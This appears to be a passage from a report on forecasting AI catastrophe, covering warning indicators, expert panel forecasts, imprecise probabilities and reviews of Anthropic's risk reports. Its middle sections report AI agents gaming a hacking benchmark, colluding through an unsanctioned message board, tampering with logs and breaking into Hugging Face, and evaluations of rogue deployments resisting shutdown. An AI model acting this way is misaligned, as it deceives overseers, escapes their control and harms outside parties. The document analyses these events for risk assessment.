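Researchers can collect data for only half of this ratio. They can count how often a recurring sign appears without a catastrophe following, but they have to judge how often it would appear before a catastrophe, because AI has never caused one on this scale.

A warning sign also has to be likely enough to be worth a forecaster's time. Karger and colleagues compare two possible warnings of a nuclear war that ends humanity. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would raise the risk dramatically, but they put its probability below 0.001%. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea that kills a few people has a probability of perhaps 1% to 10%, but it barely changes the risk. They want question writers to choose events between these extremes. This advice suits a tournament, where each question takes hours of work, better than it suits a government, which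 can watch for a very unlikely event with little effort. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues suggest a separate search for "red and green flags", events that would greatly change one side's view even if they are very unlikely.

### Several warnings, or one warning several times

If three independent warning signs each multiply the odds of catastrophe by five, together they multiply the odds by 125, which raises a 1% probability to about 56%. If all three signs provide the same information, the odds rise only fivefold and the probability reaches about 5%. In an intermediate case, where each later sign multiplies the odds by only 1.5 once the first has appeared, the odds rise about 11-fold and the probability reaches about 10%.

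Independence here means that, among futures with the same outcome, seeing one sign doesn't make the others more likely. Signs of AI progress rarely meet this condition. One new model can set records in coding, mathematics and hacking in the same week, and a forecaster who treats these records as three independent warnings counts the same improvement three times.

Forecasters seldom say how much their indicators overlap. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they never measured the overlap among the questions that divided sceptics from people concerned about AI. They expect some, since AI is more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI systems in a world where evaluators find power-seeking AI. Without an estimate of the overlap, they can't tell how participants would update if several of the events happened together.

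### Question clusters

Philip Tetlock and his colleagues have long worried that the questions a forecasting tournament can score are often not the ones that matter. An article in the magazine Luckbox gives the example of a company that wants to know about future "market conditions", which is too vague to score. A question about the average US tariff on Chinese imports on 31 January 2022 is easy to score, but the answer may not matter much to the company's plans.

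A question cluster is a set of narrow questions that together help answer a broad one. Karger and colleagues describe a cluster from 2015 about a "fourth industrial revolution", in which AI disrupts white-collar work by about 2040. Experts nominated three early signs, aiming for ones that would correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with one another.

When the outcome is rare, low correlation is a sensible test of whether two indicators provide separate evidence. Two independent signs, each with the 50% and 10% chances in the earlier example, would have a correlation of only about 0.02. So if two AI indicators usually rise together, most of the evidence the second appears to add is already in the first.

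Karger and colleagues expect clusters of indicators to be less noisy than single ones, but they concede that nobody knows how fast the link between a short-run indicator and a long-run risk weakens. They also have no objective way to check that experts chose the right indicators, so they propose an "evidence ratio" as a substitute. It divides the gap between forecasters' average answers if the indicator resolves yes and if it resolves no by how much forecasters typically differ in each case. If the average probability of catastrophe is 5% after a yes and 1% after a no, and forecasters in each case typically differ by two percentage points, the ratio is 2. If they differ by eight points, it is 0.5. A high ratio shows that forecasters agree the indicator matters, but they could all be wrong.

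### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs something close to a very large question cluster, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which surveys 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, with new questions every month. Topics include AI's abilities, its effects on jobs and science, security, and catastrophe. Roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

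The table gives median forecasts from two surveys in spring 2026, except for the last row, which gives averages. The time-horizon questions use a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need to do a software task that the model completes with a given success rate, here 80%. The last row uses the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

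| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the time horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| AI's level on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040 (change in nine months) | 8.06 (+0.20) | 7.89 (+0.39) | 7.25 (+0.07) |

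In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. By 2026, they expected the eight-hour milestone two years sooner than the experts did and considered a serious accident more likely. They had also revised their view of AI's importance about twice as much as the experts had. Despite the change in the average, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their 2025 answer.

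The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also covers artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The panel's definition requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. When the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century is included, the experts' answers imply that the odds don't reach 50% until about 2057.

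Strictly, this is a forecast of the panel's future opinion, a distinction that has already caused confusion. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its account of an earlier question of this type after readers pointed out that it had presented the answers incorrectly.

The forecast of a serious accident is probably the most useful one for early warning. Both experts and superforecasters thought that, if such an accident happens by 2050, there is a 25% chance it will happen by 2031 and a 50% chance it will happen by 2035. The median expert's overall probability is therefore roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panel members most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Organisers can score these forecasts within a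 decade, and an accident would be harmful in itself as well as a possible sign of worse harm to come.

### Benchmarks that run out early

Progress on a benchmark can overtake forecasts long before the benchmark is saturated, meaning that AI systems score too highly for it to distinguish between them. In late 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved three between them.

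The record time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was 18 minutes short of the experts'. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) states that agents can complete some tasks that would take humans weeks, though completing some long tasks is easier than succeeding at 80% of them.

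A test result that comes earlier than expected is hard to interpret as a warning. It may mean that AI is advancing faster than people thought, which would raise most forecasters' estimates of the risk. Or the test may have needed less general ability than its designers assumed. In that case the result was about as likely in safe futures as in catastrophic ones, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. Forecasters need other evidence to tell these explanations apart, such as whether the same model also does better at real work.

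### Measures that become targets

Developers compete on published scores, so they have a reason to train models for the tests. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Suppose a safety test fails 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, so that a failure has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a pass has a ratio of 0.25. Developers then train all their models to pass. If the test now fails 10% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, a failure still has a ratio of 2, but failures are rare. A pass now has a ratio of 0.95, so it provides almost no reassurance.

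McCaslin and colleagues wrote a question about whether anyone will have built an aligned general AI by 2070. To count, a system must do well on the leading alignment tests, and the median safety researcher must be at least 75% confident that it is "truly rather than deceptively aligned". The second condition makes the question harder to game, but it also makes the answer depend partly on expert opinion rather than on an objective measure alone.

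AI systems can also target a measure without help from their developers. Greenblatt (2026) describes agents that found a way to cheat on a hacking benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats. A forecaster who saw only a high score would have overestimated the agents' skill at the task and missed their dishonesty, which is better evidence about the danger than the score.

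### Scores only loosely tied to harm

A capability score can be accurate and hard to cheat on but still provide little evidence about catastrophe, because harm also depends on whether a system attempts something dangerous, whether people can stop it, and how much damage it does first. In a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters considered several hypothetical measurements of AI's ability to do AI research and predicted the effects on society under each. METR ran the survey because people who accept the same measurements disagree about what follows. Some expect automated research to transform the economy, and others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic.

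Capability is still relevant. In the 2026 panel's expert forecasts for 2100, the odds of an AI catastrophe are 5.4 times as high if progress is rapid as if it is slow. But even a forecaster who knew progress would be rapid would still have most of their uncertainty about whether a catastrophe would happen.

METR now also collects evidence about behaviour. In its June report, it grades incidents by overreach (how far an agent knowingly exceeded the limits its user had set) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection). METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It found that agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without their developers' permission, but couldn't make them robust against a determined effort to shut them down. Such findings bear more directly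 on control than coding scores do, but they are harder to turn into forecasting questions because somebody has to judge what an agent knew and intended.

### The July 2026 break-in as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on their test. The break-in grew out of that effort, and about 700 of the agents joined it.

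Forecasters had written down several relevant warning events years earlier. The first two rows of the table give average answers from McCaslin and colleagues' study, and the third gives median answers from Rosenberg and colleagues' study. The multipliers show how much participants said their probability of extinction, or of existential catastrophe in the third row, would change if the question resolved yes.

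| Event | Deadline | Sceptics' probability | Sceptics' multiplier | Concerned experts' probability | Concerned experts' multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system from a top company behaves deceptively | 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| Evaluators find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 2030 | 1% | 10 | 25% | 1 |

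The deception event has very probably happened. The question can resolve yes if an unintended action by a leading company's AI triggers an inquiry which reports that the system "acted, or may have acted, deceptively" towards its developers, and passive concealment counts. In July the agents tried to trick the scoring system and tamper with logs. A strict adjudicator might object that the inquiry must come from the company, a government or a regulator, which excludes METR. But a public report of deceptive behaviour from the company itself would also be enough.

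The power-seeking event came close to meeting the question's conditions and may have met all of them. The question's list of power-seeking behaviours includes hacking on the system's own initiative. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop, which is little for a leading model, and its developers must try to "disable or destroy" it. Stopping a group of agents while the underlying model remains in use may or may not count, depending on what "system" means.

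The evaluators' finding is further off. METR's early-2026 assessment meets only part of it, because agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment but lacked robustness against shutdown. It is unclear how far off the full finding is, partly because the criteria are ambiguous. A reader of Rosenberg and colleagues' summary asked whether they require only that surviving copies restart any copy that someone deactivates, or that the AI infiltrate secure computing clusters. The reader thought infiltration would take a human team of engineers.

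*Best practices*, a guide to writing forecasting questions, warns of "spurious resolutions", which satisfy a question's wording but not its purpose. It gives the example of a question about deaths in the South China Sea that resolves yes because a battleship accidentally runs over a fishing boat. An event can also fit a question's purpose but not its wording. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count this because the models had already been released. Anyone who uses such a question as an early warning should give this near miss most of the weight they would give a yes.

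The match between the incident and the old questions is less impressive than it looks. McCaslin and colleagues' interviews produced 75 questions, and their superforecasters expected roughly three in ten of the questions they studied closely to resolve yes. Some of the 75 were bound to resemble whatever went wrong. Anyone searching the list after an incident can also easily notice only the questions that fit.

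The participants' advance answers also show that they expected to learn little. The experts gave deception a 66% chance, so under the consistency rule for conditional forecasts, they could have raised their estimates by at most half if it occurred. They said they would raise them by about a tenth, which would take their average from 16.8% to about 18.5%. The superforecasters' average multiplier of 3.2 would take their estimate from 0.25% to 0.8%, but a few large answers probably account for much of that average, since most of their multipliers for the 2030 questions were much smaller.

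The timing of the power-seeking event may deserve a larger update than the event itself. McCaslin and colleagues asked what people would believe if it happened by 2050. The sceptics gave that a 38% chance, which implies only about a 5% chance by mid-2026 if spread evenly over the years from 2023. Someone who thinks faster progress leaves less time to prepare should be more worried by a warning in 2026 than by the same warning in 2049, but nobody had written down how much more.

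There is little evidence about whether estimates of catastrophe moved after the break-in. The panel's surveys on timelines and catastrophe both closed before it happened. Published updates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are about the speed of progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) prompted a reader to complain that forecasters measure AI's abilities with growing rigour but pay much less attention to what happens inside the systems. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which came out after the break-in, reports that the group's timelines had shortened only slightly. Those timelines are for the arrival of an AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's original model relied on METR's time horizons, and the revised one draws on company revenue and measures of how much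 AI speeds up work. None of these measures would reflect an agent breaking into another company's systems.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics typically doubted theoretical arguments for AI risk but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The July break-in is that kind of demonstration, though it fell short of the specific finding in the table. Researchers could ask the same participants the original questions now, without waiting for 2030, and compare their answers with the multipliers they gave in 2023.

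## Deciding without a single probability

Two people can give an AI catastrophe the same probability for different reasons. One may have counted how often similar systems failed, while the other may know almost nothing and have picked a number that felt reasonable. Risk analysts call randomness aleatoric uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly epistemic and that a single probability hides this.

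### The half-seen die

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You might estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one. You can be sure only that the chance is at least 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. It could be as high as 4/6, because the three hidden sides might all have stars.

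In the theory Lohn uses, the Belief in a star is 1/6 and its Plausibility is 4/6. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Once you have seen all six sides, Belief, Plausibility and probability are equal.

Evidence about AI mixes chance and ignorance in a similar way. Lohn mentions a test in which deceptive models kept up the deception 85% of the time. That figure describes chance, but experts still don't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond.

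The distinction makes no difference to a single decision under the cost–loss rule, because the rule only compares a probability with a threshold. It matters when a risk recurs or when people can learn more about it. Suppose two AI systems each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in their first year. Engineers know that the first has a 1% risk every year. The second has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would make its risk 10% a year, and is perfectly safe if it doesn't have the flaw. Over 20 years, the chance of disaster is 18% for the first system and 9% for the second. An inspection could be very valuable for the second system but useless for the first.

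Ordinary probabilities can describe this example, as long as the forecaster gives one for the flaw and another for a disaster if the flaw exists. Lohn accepts that a distribution of probabilities is better than a single one, but objects that it imposes a structure analysts can rarely justify.

### Certainty for, certainty against, and ignorance

Lohn proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*).

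| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, while an expert with the second has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker who heard only "25%" couldn't tell them apart, though it might be reasonable to respond to the first with action and to the second with research.

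The concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study started at a median of 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. Lohn shows that the two groups could in principle have had the same Belief. If the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], the 250-fold gap would come entirely from how much evidence each group saw against catastrophe. Based on the groups' arguments, Lohn thinks it more likely that their Beliefs differed too, but nobody asked the questions that would settle it.

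The weak point is the probability formula, which leaves out ignorance. If you instead divide the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the second triplet in the table gives 49.9%, and the die gives 42% rather than 33%. Lohn's formula is also extremely sensitive when evidence is scarce. Lowering *N* from 0.003 to 0.001 in the second triplet would raise the probability from 25% to 50%. Lohn explains in a note that the formula treats ignorance as a starting probability of one half. That is a strange starting point for human extinction, and someone equally ignorant about alien invasion would have to use it too.

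Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on the formula. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. In one of Lohn's worked examples, both are certain of no catastrophe for the remainder, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the entries gives

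both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

they conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other numbers by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. But if the experts meant the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, there is no conflict, and both rules give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%.

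The same choices greatly affect the extinction forecasts from the 2022 tournament, where the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

| Meaning of the remainder | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no extinction | Dempster's rule | 0.012% | 0.012% |
| Certainty of no extinction | Yager's rule | 0.011% | 3.4% |
| Certainty of no extinction | Logarithmic pooling | 1.1% | 1.1% |
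| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's rule | 3.4% | 100% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules are for experts with independent evidence. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which resembles averaging, for experts who have read the same evidence and reached different conclusions. The tournament's participants fit the second description fairly well, so 1.1% is the most defensible figure in the table. However, an analyst could get the same figure by pooling the two probabilities in the ordinary way.

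Dempster's rule gives absurd results when experts conflict strongly, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh argued in the 1980s. Suppose one expert gives 99% to a safe future and 1% to permanent tyranny, and another gives 99% to extinction and 1% to permanent tyranny. Tyranny is the only outcome both consider possible, and the rule discards the conflict between them, so the combined Belief in tyranny is 100%, even though both experts thought it very unlikely.

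Allowing that the experts may be unreliable removes most of the problem. If the analyst treats each as only 90% reliable and assigns the other 10% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives about 47% to safety, 47% to extinction, 1% to tyranny and 5% to ignorance. This is a sensible summary of a direct disagreement, but someone has to choose the 90% figure. Lohn calls the variety of methods and their sometimes strange results "an important shortcoming", and warns that people have had less practice at judging Belief and Plausibility than at judging probability.

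### Why ranges are hard to score

A simpler way to admit ignorance is to give a range. In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) ask what it means to say that the probability of rain tomorrow is between 20% and 30%. The theory for judging single probabilities is well developed, but ranges are much harder to judge.

*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) starts from a version of the Brier score that judges a probability range by whichever end is closer to the outcome. For a range from *p* to *q*, the penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. A range from 0 to 100% would always get a penalty of zero, so the score also needs to penalise width.

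If the penalty for width equals the width, a range of 25% to 75% gets a total penalty of 0.5625 whatever happens, while a flat 50% gets only 0.25, so nobody would report the range. Reducing the width penalty to a quarter of the width still rewards misreporting. The range from 25% to 75% now gets a total penalty of 0.1875 whatever happens, but 40% to 60% and 10% to 90% both get 0.21. Forecasters whose honest range is either of those do better to report 25% to 75% instead.

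Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no continuous score that gives a single number for each outcome can avoid this. Every report receives two penalties, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. If the score is strictly proper for single probabilities, the penalty pairs for those probabilities form a continuous curve, along which one penalty falls as the other rises. If a range's pair lies above the curve, some single probability does at least as well in both cases, so forecasters have no reason to report the range. If it lies below the curve, someone who believes a single probability does better by reporting the range. If it lies on the curve, the range ties with a single probability.

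The philosopher Jim Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because they are close to the truth, and that people should represent their beliefs with sets of probabilities. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that these views are incompatible.

Two proposals get around the theorem. Seidenfeld and colleagues use two scores, one for each end of the range, and the second counts only when reports tie on the first. This rewards honesty for forecasters who judge each report by its worst expected score. But prize money is a single amount, so it is hard to see how a tournament could base it on two scores ranked this way. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), decision makers announce how they will turn a range into a decision, for example by averaging it or planning for the worst case. An honest range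 can then be the best report under a proper score that picks among these procedures at random. Organisers could try this on questions that resolve, but for extinction it would fail for the same reason as every other score that depends on the outcome.

### Acting on a range

A range of probabilities can also leave it unclear what to do. Suppose a precaution costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, and the probability of that loss is somewhere between 0.38% and 3%. The precaution is worth buying only if the probability is above 1%, and the range includes values on both sides of that threshold.

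Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss two rules for such cases. One is to choose the option with the best worst case. Going without the precaution could cost an average of 3% of the loss, so this rule favours paying the 1%. The other rule permits any option that would be best under at least one probability in the range, which here means either taking the precaution or going without it. A decision-maker can combine the rules by using the worst case to choose among the permitted options.

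The worst-case rule at least gives an answer, but in this example the answer doesn't depend on the lower end of the range. A range from one in a billion to 3% would lead to the same purchase. Advocates of a precaution need only argue that the upper end is high, which is easier when less is known. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI "may lead to alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and prompt more aggressive policy. Large numbers that come from ignorance would be a good reason to investigate the danger, but they are weak evidence that it is great.

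### Precaution and unstated probabilities

Under the precautionary principle, the possibility of severe harm is a reason for protection even before anyone has established how likely the harm is. The principle would forbid almost anything if it were applied to every conceivable harm. In a passage that Tetlock and colleagues quote, Taleb and his co-authors therefore limit it to "a precise class of fat-tailed multiplicative processes" that create systemic risk.

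The restriction separates harms that stay local, such as car crashes, from harms that spread, such as pandemics. A society can recover and learn from local disasters but not from ruin, and small risks of ruin add up, so a 1% chance each year becomes a 63% chance over a century. In AI, the principle might cover agents that can copy themselves across the internet, while leaving a chatbot that invents refund policies to ordinary cost–benefit analysis.

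Tetlock and colleagues reply, as they do in the wider dispute, that even this narrower principle relies on unstated probabilities. Without probabilities, they argue, anyone with a frightening story would get "de facto veto power" over a technology, and preparing for every such threat would quickly become too expensive. They would rather state the probability judgments openly, so that people can criticise and improve them, than leave the debate to demagogues. They invited specialists in extreme value theory to join their studies, either to make forecasts or to set the thresholds of acceptable risk.

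A person can choose sensibly without having any single probability in mind. Suppose someone can have either a lottery ticket with a known 40% chance of winning or a bet on the half-seen die. They may prefer the ticket to a bet on a star, because the chance of a star could be as low as 1/6. They may also prefer it to a bet on a blank side, because that chance could be as low as 2/6. No single probability explains both choices, because a star and a blank would each have to be less than 40% likely, and one of them must come up. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. The rule behind it, which judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning, violates one of the standard axioms of rational choice, but many people find such choices reasonable on reflection.

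This answers the claim that every decision relies on one exact, hidden probability. But it doesn't show that people can decide which warnings to act on without judging probabilities, because the ends of a range are probability judgments too. The cautious gambler knows that a star has at least a 1/6 chance only because they have seen one. Tetlock and colleagues' argument therefore still holds in a weaker form: someone who dismisses a threat must think its probability is below some level, though they needn't know how far below.

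Evidence about how a disaster would happen is sometimes enough for such a rough judgment. Physicists dismissed the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth because cosmic rays had produced more energetic collisions for billions of years. They didn't rely on any forecaster's record. Nobody has a comparable argument that the risk from AI is low.

Precaution is also little help when both choices could lead to catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that restricting AI could raise the risk of extinction. Someone who agreed, but also feared leaving AI alone, would have to judge at least which choice was more likely to end in extinction.

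### How developers describe the risk

An AI company has to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can resolve a question about catastrophe. Anthropic states its conclusions about this risk mainly in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe.

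Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusion about misalignment on a chain of claims, including that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

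Readers can assign very different probabilities to the same words. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means 75%, the chance that misalignment occurs and its harm isn't mitigated is 0.25%. If they mean 10% and 55%, it is 4.5%. An official who would act at 1% would therefore act on the second reading but not the first.

Numbers don't prevent this kind of misunderstanding either. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15% probability of doom as techno-optimistic, a figure they consider about a thousand times too high for that label. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears, and they would rather drop the numbers. But their example is at least as strong an argument against words, because readers could tell what Khan meant by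 optimism only from the 15%, and would not have known if she had just called the risk "low".

Anthropic's approach has the advantage that outsiders can examine its reasons immediately. Anthropic supports its claim that unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of the models themselves. A reviewer can ask whether these are independent. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, several kinds of evidence could fail together, much as a single advance can raise scores on several AI benchmarks.

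METR has reviewed several of these assessments, and has generally accepted the rating while criticising the argument for it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It agreed partly because the model had been deployed for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is reassuring about frequent problems but provides little evidence about rare ones. With 95% confidence, six weeks without a major incident would rule out only a weekly probability above about 39%.

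Anthropic's February 2026 report also assessed the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A forecasting tournament couldn't have produced a correction so quickly, because forecasts can't be scored until the outcome is known.

METR's conclusions can go beyond what its tests establish. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged Mythos 5 "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, drawing on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

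Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report more closely in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

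Lohn's triplet helps explain this position. The reviewers saw a great deal of ignorance about whether the models were misaligned, but real evidence that they would not cause a catastrophe, because their abilities were limited. Calling the risk "low" hides that difference. It matters for the next model because evidence that a model is too weak to cause a disaster stops applying as models improve, while ignorance about whether they are misaligned can remain.

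In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outside readers can check only part of this. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it made no redactions. METR's evaluators saw far more for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to rely largely on METR's word for the conclusion, and METR has no track record on catastrophes to judge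 it by.
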